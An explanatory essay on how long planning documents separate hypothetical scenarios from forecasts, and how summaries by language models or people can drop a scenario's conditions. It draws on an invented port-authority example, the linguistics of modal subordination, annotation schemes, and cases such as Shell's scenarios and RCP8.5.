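# Do language models keep hypothetical scenarios separate from forecasts over long documents?

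## What separates a scenario from a forecast

A forecast states what its author expects to happen. A scenario describes a course of events under stated assumptions, and its author does not present it as a prediction. Governments, companies and research bodies publish both, often in one document. They budget on the forecast and use the scenarios to check whether their plans would work in a future they do not expect. These documents are long, and many readers now use large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to search, summarise or extend them. The output can omit a scenario's assumptions, which leads to a scenario-to-forecast error, where a statement that holds only within a scenario is reported as a prediction about the real world.

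Take an invented port authority whose long-term planning report runs to two hundred pages and contains, among much else, these statements:

- We expect traffic to grow by 2% a year to 2030.
- Scenario A: trade slows.
- Scenario B: a canal closes in 2031 and traffic doubles by 2033.

The 2% line is a forecast, so the authority will have been wrong if traffic falls steadily from now to 2030. Scenario B would not be wrong if the canal stayed open, because the planners never claimed that it would close. At 2% a year, traffic takes about 35 years to double, so a reader who mistakes Scenario B for the authority's forecast will expect a very different amount of traffic.

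In a conditional forecast, the author states what they expect if a named condition holds, as in "If the canal closes in 2031, we expect traffic to double by 2033." This commits the authority to the doubling only if the canal closes, so the forecast can't be tested if it stays open. Scenario B may rest on such a forecast, or the planners may simply have stipulated the doubling to see whether the quays could handle it.

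A scenario label, here "Scenario B", is the heading, phrase or clause that makes the statements after it hypothetical. Its scope is the text it applies to. The scope is obvious in a three-line extract, but in the full document the chapter on Scenario B might run for thirty pages, and most of its sentences would look exactly like forecasts if read alone.

### How professionals draw the line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario in its glossary *AR6 WGI Annex VII* as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a coherent set of assumptions. The glossary adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". The Scottish Fiscal Commission, which forecasts Scotland's tax revenue and social security spending, defines a forecast as a considered prediction of an expected outcome.

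The meaning of "projection" is less settled. For the IPCC, a projection depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, from California's utilities regulator (CPUC), repeats the panel's distinction between a climate forecast, which estimates how the climate will actually evolve, and a climate projection, which simulates the climate's response to a scenario of future emissions. British official statisticians use the word more narrowly. In the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Forecasts and projections*, a projection extends past trends and ignores outside factors such as planned policy changes, which a forecast takes into account. Under that definition, the port's 2% figure would be a projection if the planners had only extended the last decade's growth, and a forecast if they had also allowed for something like a coming change in tariffs.

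American accountants define the difference most exactly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its *AT Section 301* defines a financial forecast as presenting the results that management expects, given the conditions it expects. A financial projection presents the results that management would expect given one or more hypothetical assumptions, which are conditions that management does not necessarily expect to occur. A projection answers a question of the form "What would happen if...?", so it is a conditional forecast.

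Under the same standard, only a forecast is appropriate for general use, for example in a document offering shares to the public, because those readers cannot question management about the assumptions. A bank negotiating a loan can, so it may receive a projection. Someone who has only a summary of the port report is in much the same position as the investor, because they cannot ask anyone whether the report said "traffic doubles" or "if traffic doubles".

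The IPCC's older *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* says that a projection becomes a forecast once somebody calls it "most likely". The figures can stay the same, but an author now vouches for them. Someone summarizing carelessly can also turn a projection into a forecast without any author having decided to do so.

### Certainty, truth and calibration are different matters

The modal status of a statement is whether a text presents it as a fact, a forecast, a possibility, or something true only under an assumption. Researchers also use "modal" to describe how plausible an event is, however a text presents it. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), a study of how language models represent plausibility, sorts events into classes such as probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (chilling it with snow) and impossible. A canal closure could be probable and still appear in the port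 report only as an assumption.

People confuse modal status with certainty more easily than with any other property. "Traffic will probably grow by about 2% a year" is a forecast, even though it sounds less certain than "In Scenario B, traffic certainly doubles," which only describes a scenario. A hedge, a word or phrase such as "may" or "suggests" that weakens commitment to a claim, makes a statement less certain but does not move it into or out of a scenario. *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) follows earlier linguists in keeping the two apart when labeling uncertain language. It classes "It may be raining" as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and "If it rains, we'll stay in" as condition.

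The separation matters for measurement. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, study what happens to expressed certainty when a language model rewrites a text. They suppose a function c that gives the certainty of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the change for an original x_o and a model's version x_M as

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o).

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds surer than the source. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's radiology report named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation of a finding, and a model's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease outright. In the port example, the original is "In Scenario B, traffic certainly doubles by 2033", and the rewrite is "Traffic will certainly double by 2033". Both are equally emphatic, so δ can be zero even though the rewrite contains a forecast that the authority never made. A rater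 might read the missing condition as added confidence and score the rewrite higher, but the definition doesn't require this. Studies of hedging therefore provide evidence about a related fault, and a model could do well on them while still losing track of which claims belong to a scenario.

Whether a scenario comes true does not affect whether it was a forecast. Suppose that the canal does close in 2031 and that traffic has doubled by 2033. A 2026 summary with the line "the port authority forecasts a doubling of traffic" would still be wrong, because the authority made no such forecast. This is an error of faithfulness, the degree to which a summary contains only what its source supports. A summary can also be faithful but false, if it accurately reports a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

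A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts. For example, events to which she gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. A bare scenario has no probability attached, so it can't be scored for calibration. A conditional forecast with a probability can be, but only in cases where its condition came about. Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate from both factuality and calibration. Modal status needs to be treated as separate from all three.

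### What dropping the condition does to a number

Suppose that the port's planners put figures on their beliefs. They give the canal a 0.2 chance of closing in 2031. If it closes, they think the chance of traffic doubling by 2033 is 0.7; if it stays open, 0.1. Reading the upright bar as "given", the overall chance of a doubling is

P(doubling) = P(closure) × P(doubling | closure) + P(no closure) × P(doubling | no closure)

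= 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22.

If a model writes "the authority sees a 70% chance that traffic doubles by 2033", it has copied a real figure from the source but left out the closure that the figure assumes. The reader then believes the chance is 70%, when the planners put it at 22%. Writing only "traffic doubles by 2033" is more misleading, because it suggests a chance near 100%.

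The size of the error follows a simple rule:

P(doubling | closure) − P(doubling) = P(no closure) × [P(doubling | closure) − P(doubling | no closure)].

In this example, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Dropping the condition does little harm when the condition is nearly sure to hold or hardly affects the outcome. With a 0.9 chance of closure, the true figure would be 0.64, and 0.7 would be a tolerable approximation. But planners often build scenarios around unlikely, consequential events, for which both factors are large.

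The gap can reverse a decision. A new terminal might cost 100 million and bring in 250 million if traffic doubles, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of doubling is 0.7, the terminal has an expected gain of 75 million, but at 0.22 it has an expected loss of 45 million.

Adding a hedge does not fix this. "Traffic could double by 2033" describes an event with a probability of 0.22 as well as it describes one with a probability of 0.7. The board would still not know that the outcome depends on a canal.

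### The errors, one by one

The table sets sentences from the port report beside faulty versions of them.

| Error | Port report | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Condition dropped | In Scenario B, a canal closes in 2031 and traffic doubles by 2033. | Traffic doubles by 2033. |
| "Could" raised to "will" | If the canal closes, ships could queue for days. | If the canal closes, ships will queue for days. |
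| Two scenarios merged | Scenario A: trade slows. Scenario B: a canal closes in 2031 and traffic doubles by 2033. | In one scenario trade slows, a canal closes in 2031 and traffic doubles by 2033. |
| Scenario promoted to the expected case | Scenario B: a canal closes in 2031 and traffic doubles by 2033. | The authority expects a canal to close in 2031 and traffic to double by 2033. |
| Over-hedging | We expect traffic to grow by 2% a year to 2030. | In one possible future, traffic grows by 2% a year to 2030. |

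Dropping the condition is the version of this mistake that researchers have isolated most cleanly. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems, the software that stores notes for a language model between conversations. In one of its test essays, a character named Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The model is then asked whether Sylas would draw one after meditating. The correct answer is no, but if the system has stored "Sylas draws elaborate maps", the model will answer yes. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), which classifies faults in summaries, has a broader category called decontextualization, for cases where losing crucial context changes the meaning. People also make this mistake, and the Office for Statistics Regulation tells the British public to watch for abbreviated claims that leave out key assumptions.

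Certainty inflation is restating a claim with more confidence than the source expressed. Changing "could" to "will" does this even when the condition is kept, as it is in the table. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) reports a case from summaries of recorded meetings and interviews, in which a judge's ruling could allow students to graduate but the model wrote that the judge "has allowed" it. The paper classifies this as a tense and modality error.

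Merged scenarios are easy to overlook because everything in the summary appears somewhere in the source and the label is still there. But the planners never described a world in which trade slows while the port's traffic doubles. The closest category in Tang and colleagues' scheme is mis-referencing, where a summary attaches a real property to the wrong thing. In one example, a model described "the current fleet" as over budget, when the over-budget fleet in the source was its planned replacement.

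Promotion differs from a dropped condition in that the sentence still mentions the closure, but as something the authority expects rather than as an assumption. A check that only searches for the word "canal" would therefore miss the error. Similar errors occur in conversation summaries. Tang and colleagues count "stating opinion as fact" as an error, and *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) includes "viewpoint distortion", in which a summary presents something a speaker said as fact. Those errors leave out who made the claim, rather than the assumption behind it as in the port report.

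Over-hedging is the reverse error, in which a model presents a real forecast or fact as hypothetical, or as less certain than it was. It deserves equal attention in any test, because a model could avoid every scenario-to-forecast error by writing "in one possible future" before each sentence. A harbour board reading such a summary would not learn what the authority expects, and the board needs the 2% figure to set a budget.

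### How a language model produces a summary

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds it to the end, and the process repeats. To get a summary, a user supplies the document and an instruction, and the model continues from there.

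These probabilities describe what text is likely to come next. A model given the port report may assign "doubles" a probability close to 1 after the words "In Scenario B, traffic", because traffic doubles in that scenario. That probability does not measure how likely a canal is to close.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once, including the instruction, the document and the output so far. Text outside the window doesn't affect the next token unless someone puts it back, in full or as a shorter note. Garg and colleagues attribute models' trouble staying consistent over long tasks to the limited window, and memory systems exist to work around it. A model also has parametric knowledge, which it learned in training rather than from the text in front of it. That may include a good deal about real canals, but nothing about an unpublished port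 report. If the thirty pages on Scenario B are replaced by the note "traffic doubles by 2033", the model can't recover the condition attached to that claim, so its next summary can match the note and still be wrong about the port.

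## How language marks a statement as hypothetical across many sentences

The sentence "Traffic doubles by 2033" contains no word that connects it with Scenario B, but someone who reads the port report from the start still makes the connection. Linguists have studied how readers do this since the 1970s. Their explanation begins with how the word "if" works within a single sentence.

### What an if-clause does

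In 1975 the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that "if" often restricts the cases a sentence is about, rather than linking two complete statements as "and" does. In "Usually, if a ship arrives at night, it waits for a pilot", the if-clause limits "usually" to night arrivals, so daytime arrivals are irrelevant. *Conditionals* (Kratzer 1991, first published in 1986) extended this idea to if-clauses in general. In a passage that the linguist Janneke Huitink quotes, Kratzer calls the history of the conditional "the story of a syntactic mistake", because natural languages have no "if ... then" connective of the kind found in logic textbooks.

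On this view, an if-clause restricts the possibilities that a modal word such as "must", "might", "would" or "will" ranges over. Linguists call these possibilities "possible worlds", meaning complete ways things could be, and context determines which of them are relevant. Roberts (2015), in *Modal Subordination*, contrasts two uses of "must". Someone who concludes from satellite data that it must be raining in Seattle is talking about the worlds that fit the evidence. Someone who says that drivers in Missouri must signal before turning right is talking about the worlds in which drivers obey the law.

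The truth conditions are short. Let β be the set of relevant worlds, which for a forecaster are the futures that the evidence leaves open. Let C be the worlds where the canal closes and D the worlds where traffic doubles. In a notation simplified from Keshet and Abney (2024), in *Intensional anaphora*:

- "If the canal closes, traffic might double" is true when at least one world in β ∩ C is also in D.
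- "If the canal closes, traffic must double" is true when every world in β ∩ C is also in D, or β ∩ C ⊆ D.

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Suppose the planners consider five futures. The canal closes in only one of them, and traffic doubles only in that one. The "must" sentence is true because its if-clause limits it to that future. Without the if-clause, "Traffic must double" requires β ⊆ D, which is false because traffic doesn't double in the other four.

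Kratzer's full theory also ranks the worlds so that strange ones can be ignored. *Modal subordination is neither modal nor subordinate...discuss* (AnderBois 2008) describes this ranking as a second set of background assumptions that limits the modal to the closest worlds. For example, a planner who says that traffic would double if the canal closed is presumably ignoring futures in which a pandemic also stops trade that month.

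Many conditionals contain no modal word, as in "If the canal closes, traffic doubles". Kratzer assumes that these contain a silent "must", which is the most disputed part of the theory. The planners in the earlier example put the chance of doubling at 0.7 if the canal closes. If the sentence contained a silent "must", they should reject it outright, because traffic fails to double in some of the futures where the canal closes. But they would more naturally call it 70% likely. Some philosophers therefore drop the silent modal and say that the if-clause restricts the information against which a listener judges the main clause. In both accounts, the listener sets aside the futures in which the canal stays open.

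### How the assumption reaches the next sentence

A scenario rarely fits into one sentence. Roberts (1987, 1989) gave the first general account of how an assumption carries over to later sentences, calling this modal subordination. In the standard example, Gretel tells Hansel, "A wolf might come in. It would eat you first!" Gretel need not have a particular wolf in mind. The second sentence has no if-clause, but Hansel understands it as "if a wolf came in, it would eat you first".

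Roberts gives two reasons why "might" doesn't simply apply across both sentences. First, words like "might" and "every" generally apply only within their own sentence. After "Every farmer planted his fields last spring", a speaker can't add "He is now preparing to harvest" and mean each farmer. Second, the resulting claim would be too weak. Gretel would be saying only that the wolf might be one that would eat Hansel first, but she is committed to Hansel being eaten first if a wolf gets in.

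"Would" has a slot for a restriction, which the listener fills from what came before. Roberts originally described this as accommodation, Lewis's term for when listeners supply, without comment, an assumption that a remark needs to make sense. Most later accounts treat the slot more like a pronoun, which has to refer to something earlier in the text.

Accommodation alone permits some unacceptable sentences. The linguist Bart Geurts objected that the original theory did not rule out "Wilma may have bought a car. Fred can drive it, too", which sounds wrong unless there is a particular car. Roberts replies that the choice of modal matters, because "Fred could borrow it" is fine in a similar conversation. "Can" requires a set of worlds that includes the actual one, whereas "could" also works with worlds that may be merely imagined. Roberts suggests that "will" and "would" differ similarly.

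This would explain why "It will eat you first" is a poor continuation of "A wolf might come in". The worlds where a wolf comes in may not include the actual one, so "will" can't be restricted to them. Instead, it covers every future that is still open, including those with no wolf for "it" to refer to. The continuation sounds better if Gretel has seen a particular wolf outside, because then that wolf exists in all of those futures.

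The rule can't be quite that simple, because a sentence with "will" can readily continue a hypothetical that an earlier sentence introduced with "if". Roberts considers "The birds will get hungry", which on its own is a forecast and is wrong if the birds stay well fed. After "If Edna forgets to fill the birdfeeder, she will feel very bad", the same sentence is restricted to futures in which Edna forgets, so the speaker isn't wrong if she remembers and the birds eat all winter. Perhaps "will" works here because the previous sentence already contains a "will" with the same restriction. Klecha (2011), in *Optional and Obligatory Modal Subordination*, argues that English modals differ individually in whether they must take up a restriction of this kind, with "will" requiring it and "gonna" merely allowing it.

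The bird example is the closest parallel to the port report. The same five words are a forecast in one place and a conditional statement in another, depending only on the preceding sentence.

Restrictions also accumulate across sentences. In "A wolf might come in. If I hid, it would eat you first!", the listener understands the second sentence to depend on both the wolf coming in and the speaker hiding. Roberts gives a longer example in which a speaker wonders what would happen if Audrey met a sorcerer, remarks that sorcerers often have leprechaun companions and that leprechauns sometimes have gold, and concludes that Audrey might get some of it. The conclusion depends on the sorcerer, the leprechaun and the gold, each introduced in a different sentence. Similarly, a claim twenty pages into a scenario chapter can depend on the chapter's opening assumption and several later ones.

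According to AnderBois's summary of Roberts's 1989 paper, listeners can make these assumptions only if the earlier text explicitly introduced what they assume and the new sentence makes sense as a continuation of the same hypothetical story. So if an editor cuts the sentence that introduces the canal closure and keeps the rest, later readers have nothing to reconstruct the condition from.

A hypothetical passage can also include facts about the real world. In an example that AnderBois takes from the linguist Matthew Stone, someone says that a wolf might walk in, but that "we would be safe because John has a gun". The next sentence says that John would use the gun to shoot the wolf, so it refers to both a real gun and an imaginary wolf. A scenario chapter constantly mixes the real and the imaginary, because planners work out what an imagined closure would do to real quays.

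### The same example in symbols

Keshet and Abney give one of the clearest recent formal accounts, in which the descriptions in a text remain available for later use. One of their examples is "A wolf might enter. It would eat Tasty Tim." A later pronoun or modal can refer back to a description such as "wolf that enters" without requiring a particular wolf.

The first sentence introduces a description, to which they attach the label W:

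W ≡ x is a wolf in world w, and x enters in world w.

Σw W stands for all the worlds in which something fits W. The sentence then means MIGHT(Σw W), which is true if there is at least one such world.

The second sentence contains "would", which they analyze as a kind of "must" with two slots. The first slot is for the restriction and the second for what the speaker claims. There is no if-clause to fill the first slot, so it takes the worlds already collected under W. The claim gets its own label:

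E ≡ W, and x eats Tim in world w.

The whole sentence becomes

MUST(Σw W, Σw E).

The formula means that every world where a wolf enters is one where a wolf enters and eats Tim. Because E includes W, the pronoun "it" has a wolf to refer to in each of those worlds. The formula does not cover worlds where no wolf enters.

In the port report, the label would store the description "a canal closes in 2031". The sentence "Traffic would double by 2033" then has the form MUST(Σw W, Σw E), where W is the closure and E is both the closure and the doubling. If a summarizer copies the sentence without the stored description, the formula's first slot is empty, and a reader will most likely fill it with every future that seems possible.

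The theory also predicts when a later sentence that isn't hypothetical can refer back to something introduced in a hypothetical one. Keshet and Abney compare "Andrea might be eating a cheeseburger. It is large", which is unacceptable, with a remark that there must be an animal in the shed, which can be followed by "It's making quite a racket!" They propose that a pronoun can be used only if its stored description fits something in every possible world the conversation has left open. There is an animal in the shed in all the worlds left open after "must", but the worlds left open after "might" include some where Andrea is eating nothing.

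Earlier theories, including Stone's, required only that the thing referred to exist. Keshet and Abney test this with a mayoral election between five known candidates. Late on election night, someone who hasn't seen the news says that there might already be a winner. That person can't continue with "She is a woman", even if they believe that the only candidate who could have won is a woman. That candidate certainly exists, but it's still open whether anyone fits the description "winner" yet. As in most of this literature, the evidence is largely linguists' judgments about sentences they made up, though Keshet and Abney also use some sentences from television scripts and books.

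Pronouns help readers notice that context is missing. Anyone who finds "It would eat you first" on a slip of paper will ask what "it" is. But modal subordination doesn't need a pronoun. When Hansel asks "What if a wolf gets in?" and Gretel answers "We're in trouble!", her answer applies only if a wolf gets in, although the same words could describe the present. Similarly, "Traffic will double by 2033" may depend on an earlier assumption, but the sentence seems complete on its own. Such self-contained sentences, often with a number in them, are also the ones people most like to quote.

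### Headings, opening phrases and where they stop

Planning documents seldom repeat "if the canal closes". They use "In this scenario" once, and the sentences that follow continue the scenario. The French linguist Michel Charolles called phrases like this framing adverbials. They stand at the beginning of a sentence and can apply to a series of sentences after it. Other examples are "In 2031", "In Rotterdam" and "According to the planners". When the phrase comes at the end of a sentence, as in "Traffic doubles in this scenario", it is a much weaker signal that the next sentence belongs to the scenario too.

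In Kratzer's terms, the phrase supplies a restriction for each modal that follows. It can also apply to sentences in the plain present tense, which is common in scenarios ("traffic doubles, ships queue"). Roberts shows that the verb form matters, using the example of a man who picks up a muffin every morning and has it at work. "He buys a cup of coffee, too" continues the description of his routine, but "It's being baked" does not, because the present progressive refers to a particular muffin at the present moment. Similarly, "Ships queue for days" fits easily into Scenario B, while "Ships are queuing for days" is more likely to read as a report of current events.

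English has no word that marks the end of a frame, so readers have to infer it. The clearest signal is another phrase of the same kind, as when "In Scenario A" ends Scenario B. A phrase of a different kind, such as "In 2033", may only open a smaller frame inside the first. The author can also return to the real world with "At present" or "We expect". A new heading usually ends a scenario, but a subheading might not, and converting a formatted report to plain text may remove the difference between the two.

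Writers can also leave a hypothesis for a single sentence. Roberts compares two continuations of "An earthquake might hit San Francisco". A speaker who adds "That would upset me" is imagining being upset by an earthquake, while one who adds "That upsets me" is already upset by the possibility. The port's planners might likewise write "The canal might close. That worries the shipping lines." The shipping lines are already worried, though the closure is only a possibility.

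A sentence with "will" can be hypothetical or a forecast, and its wording doesn't show which. Let Q be the worlds in which ships queue for days. Inside Scenario B, "Ships will queue for days" means that ships queue in every relevant future in which the canal closes (β ∩ C ⊆ Q). Elsewhere in the report, it means that the planners forecast queues whether or not the canal closes (β ⊆ Q). "Would" at least suggests that the sentence depends on an assumption, but doesn't identify it.

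### How researchers turn this into labeled data

To study such distinctions at scale, researchers ask people to label texts using a fixed scheme, then train or test software on the labels. *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these labeled collections and finds that most cover only a narrow type of uncertainty.

FactBank, which Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky published in 2009, labels events in news articles by how certain a given source is that each one did or did not happen. The same event can be certain for a minister but only possible for the reporter. Another label marks events the source doesn't commit to either way. Its human annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels are close to modal status, but they don't record which assumption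 an event depends on.

In BioScope, a collection of biomedical texts, annotators mark words that signal speculation or negation, such as "may" or "not", and the part of the sentence each word affects, called its scope. The scope never extends past the sentence. That is reasonable for "may", but it means the annotations can't record that a heading applies to thirty pages.

The 2010 i2b2 challenge, a competition in extracting information from hospital records, had a separate label for hypotheticals. Annotators sorted each medical problem into one of six classes: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, or associated with someone other than the patient. In "Return to the clinic if you develop a fever", the fever is hypothetical. In "She gets short of breath when climbing stairs", the breathlessness is conditional. The names are a little misleading for scenario planners, because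 a "conditional" problem in this scheme is one the patient does have, but only in certain circumstances. Scenario B's doubling of traffic is closer to the hypothetical fever.

More recent schemes also tend to focus on short passages. Kolagar and Zarcone distinguish conditions from lack of knowledge and list five levels at which a text can express uncertainty: word, phrase, sentence, section and whole text. They annotate only words and phrases, so their data doesn't include a label such as "Scenario B" at the top of a chapter. Annotating even words and phrases is difficult. Two linguists who checked GPT-4's annotations of 15 articles accepted 58.8% of the elements.

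Ningrum and colleagues use 975 separate sentences from 312 journal articles. Their annotators mark whether each sentence explicitly expresses missing or imprecise knowledge, and whether the uncertainty belongs to the article's authors or to an earlier study they cite. The second label is valuable because it records who is committed to a claim. Under their definition, "Traffic doubles by 2033" would correctly count as free of uncertainty, but a collection of single sentences can't show whether the claim was hypothetical in its original context.

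Modal dependency annotation, which Meagan Vigus and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the closest fit for scenario documents. Annotators draw a tree for the whole document, with the author near the top. They attach each event to the person whose view the text is presenting, and label the link with how certain that person is and whether they affirm or deny the event. Two experts tried the scheme on six documents with 377 events and agreed closely. In 2021, Jiarui Yao and colleagues used crowdworkers to annotate 353 news articles about Covid-19, with about 24,000 events, and trained a program to build the trees. News articles are short and contain few extended scenarios, so neither study shows how well people would agree about a long planning report. The structure is still suitable, because the canal's closure could be a point on the tree, with every event that depends on it underneath, however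 many pages apart they are.

### Five sentences from the port report

Suppose the chapter on Scenario B contains the sentences below, in this order but spread over several pages. The second column gives each sentence's status in the full report, and the third shows how it reads on its own.

| Sentence | Status in the report | Read alone |
|---|---|---|
| In Scenario B, a canal closes in 2031 and traffic doubles by 2033. | Scenario | Scenario |
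| Ships will queue for days outside the harbour. | Holds only if the canal closes | Forecast |
| If fuel prices also rise, some shipping lines will move to a rival port. | Holds only if the canal closes and fuel prices rise | Conditional forecast that depends on fuel prices alone |
| The authority would need a second terminal. | Holds only if the canal closes | Hypothetical, with no stated assumption |
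| The port has six deep-water berths. | Fact | Fact |

The sentence about queues no longer shows any sign of being hypothetical. The error in the fuel sentence is harder to catch. That sentence still contains an "if", so someone checking for missing conditions may pass it, and the word "also" is the only sign of another assumption. The board could then prepare to lose customers whenever oil becomes expensive, although the planners had assumed that the canal would be closed as well.

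The sentence about the terminal is safer to quote, because "would" should prompt a careful reader to look for the condition. The berths appear in the scenario chapter, but the port has them whether or not the canal closes. A summary that says "In Scenario B, the port has six deep-water berths" over-hedges by presenting a fact as part of the hypothesis. An annotator therefore has to label each sentence in the chapter separately, according to whether it depends on the closure.

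## How planners write scenarios and how readers mistake them for forecasts

Scenario planning began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where Herman Kahn and colleagues wrote out different paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to show the US Air Force how many ways events might go. Millett (2009) records in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that Kahn always presented these stories as strictly hypothetical. Large companies took up the method in the early 1970s, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made it famous.

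### What Shell wanted from its scenarios

Pierre Wack, who led the scenario work at Shell, argues in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. He says forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, so their record looks good until a company most needs a warning. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

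In September 1972 Wack's team presented Shell's top managers with six scenarios in two families. In the A family, the oil supply was disrupted around 1975 and prices rose steeply. In the B family, enough oil remained available, as most Shell managers assumed it would. The planners wrote the B family largely to show how much would have to go right. One of its scenarios, nicknamed "three miracles", required huge oil finds in every producing region at once, governments willing to pump oil faster than they could spend the proceeds, and no wars or accidents, because there would be no spare capacity to cover one. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of a sufficient find at 30% in each region. Even with only three regions, the chance of all three finds would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% if they were independent.

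In his own account of Shell's planning before the 1973 oil crisis, Wack calls the A family of scenarios "the most likely outcome". By 1973 the planners regarded a disruption as certain and were unsure only of its date, its size and how everyone would react. Yet people often cite Shell as a company that prepared for the crisis without predicting it. Under the IPCC's older definition, the words "most likely" alone would make the A family a forecast. The package therefore included one future that the planners expected and another that they thought close to impossible, and they called both scenarios. A reader needs the planners' commentary to tell the two apart, and a summarizer short of space may well cut the commentary first.

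Wack considered the 1972 exercise a partial failure because at most a third of Shell's critical decision centers acted on it. The planners concluded that their real task was to change how managers pictured the world. That goal gives scenario writers a reason to write vividly, even though imagining an event can make people judge it more probable.

### The argument over probabilities

The University of Oxford teaches a version of scenario planning in which a good scenario must be plausible but need not be probable. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) define plausible as neither too improbable nor too familiar. They don't assign probabilities to scenarios because they think nobody can calculate precise ones in turbulent conditions.

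In early 2016, about 25 managers at Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines, met for three days to write scenarios for 2040. The company started with twelve and kept three: a highly connected world, one where India and China use technology to rival the United States, and one where only some groups benefit from digital technology. After that, nobody had to decide which future was most likely, but anyone proposing an investment had to explain how each of the three would affect it. The company rejected proposals that left this out.

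Millett collects other reasons for leaving probabilities out. Numbers look more precise than they are and distract from the story. Managers may plan only for the likeliest scenario, when an unlikely one could matter more. Teams that agree a future is plausible can rarely agree on how probable it is. Shell's planners also objected that probabilities should add up to 1 across a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and a handful of stories about the distant future is far from complete. For the same reason, planners who advise treating all scenarios as equally likely can't mean it literally, since giving three scenarios a probability of one third each would leave none for any other future.

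Millett nevertheless favors probabilities in many cases, arguing that managers don't treat scenarios equally in practice. They drift toward the ones that suit the company's culture and hopes, and having to state a probability makes them explain why. The method Millett used at the research company Battelle starts with up to 24 factors. Each factor has two to four possible outcomes, each with a starting probability. Experts estimate how much each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others. A program then adjusts the probabilities and groups the outcomes into scenarios according to how often each combination occurs. Millett is even willing to call scenarios forecasts in a broad sense, since every forecast rests on assumptions.

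The evidence on both sides is thin. Millett relies on experience from more than 100 projects, mostly with Battelle's own method, and the Oxford authors report cases that some of them helped to run. Neither compares companies that used probabilities with those that did not.

In the port example, each side is partly right. Under Rolls-Royce's rule, the planners would have to notice that a new terminal makes money in Scenario B and loses money in Scenario A, but they still wouldn't know whether to build it. If the terminal costs 100 million and would bring in 250 million after a doubling, it breaks even when the chance of a doubling is 100/250, or 0.4. The planners only need to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.4. If they can't, they can still look for a cheaper plan that does tolerably well in both scenarios, such as buying the land and waiting.

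### Stories told from the future

Many scenario authors leave out the future tense as well as the probabilities. According to Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, the typical product is a story told by someone in the future, who recounts how that future came about. Scenario B might read like this:

> It is spring 2034. Traffic through the port had been growing by about 2% a year until the canal closed in October 2031. By Christmas, ships were queuing for days outside the harbour. The port had six deep-water berths and could not build more in time. Fuel prices rose the following year, and some shipping lines left for a rival port. Even so, traffic had doubled by the end of 2033.

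Nothing in the grammar marks this as hypothetical. The words "if" and "would" are gone, and the plain past tense normally reports what happened. Even the progressive ("ships were queuing") fits here, though it sounds out of place in a present-tense scenario.

The passage also mixes several kinds of statement. The port's six deep-water berths are real. The 2% growth is the authority's real forecast, which the narrator reports as something that has already happened. The canal closure and the queues exist only in the scenario. The departure of the shipping lines also depended on higher fuel prices, but the narrator says only that prices rose, so even a reader who knows the passage is a scenario can't tell that this was a second assumption.

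If a summarizer copies the last sentence without the label, the date is the only remaining clue. A reader in 2026 knows that nobody can report on 2033. But a summarizer might fix the odd tense by writing "traffic will double by 2033", which turns the sentence into a believable forecast. Even if the tense is left alone, the date will stop being a clue once 2033 is over, so it won't help someone who finds the sentence in an archive in 2035. The date can fail as a clue even earlier for a language model, because its parametric knowledge stops when its training does. Unless the prompt or some other source supplies today's date, the model may be unable to determine whether the year in the story has passed.

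### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In a well-documented case from climate science, readers came to treat a scenario called RCP8.5 as the expected outcome. RCP8.5 is one of four emissions pathways that scientists developed around 2011 so that climate modelers could run the same experiments. The 8.5 is the change in the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square meter. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* that RCP8.5 assumed a world without climate policy and had higher emissions than about nine in ten of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature. The IPCC's best estimate was that RCP8.5 would lead to 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of the century.

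Some researchers nonetheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which suggests that it will happen if nobody acts. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modelers who developed the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. RCP8.5 kept its name throughout, but the name doesn't indicate how likely the modelers thought the scenario was.

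Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged people to stop using the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. Other researchers defended it later that year. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reports that the pathway was within 1% of actual cumulative emissions and was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. But a cumulative total changes slowly, so it can stay close to a pathway while yearly emissions move away from it. McSweeney and colleagues note that over the past decade emissions have tracked RCP4.5, a middle pathway, more closely.

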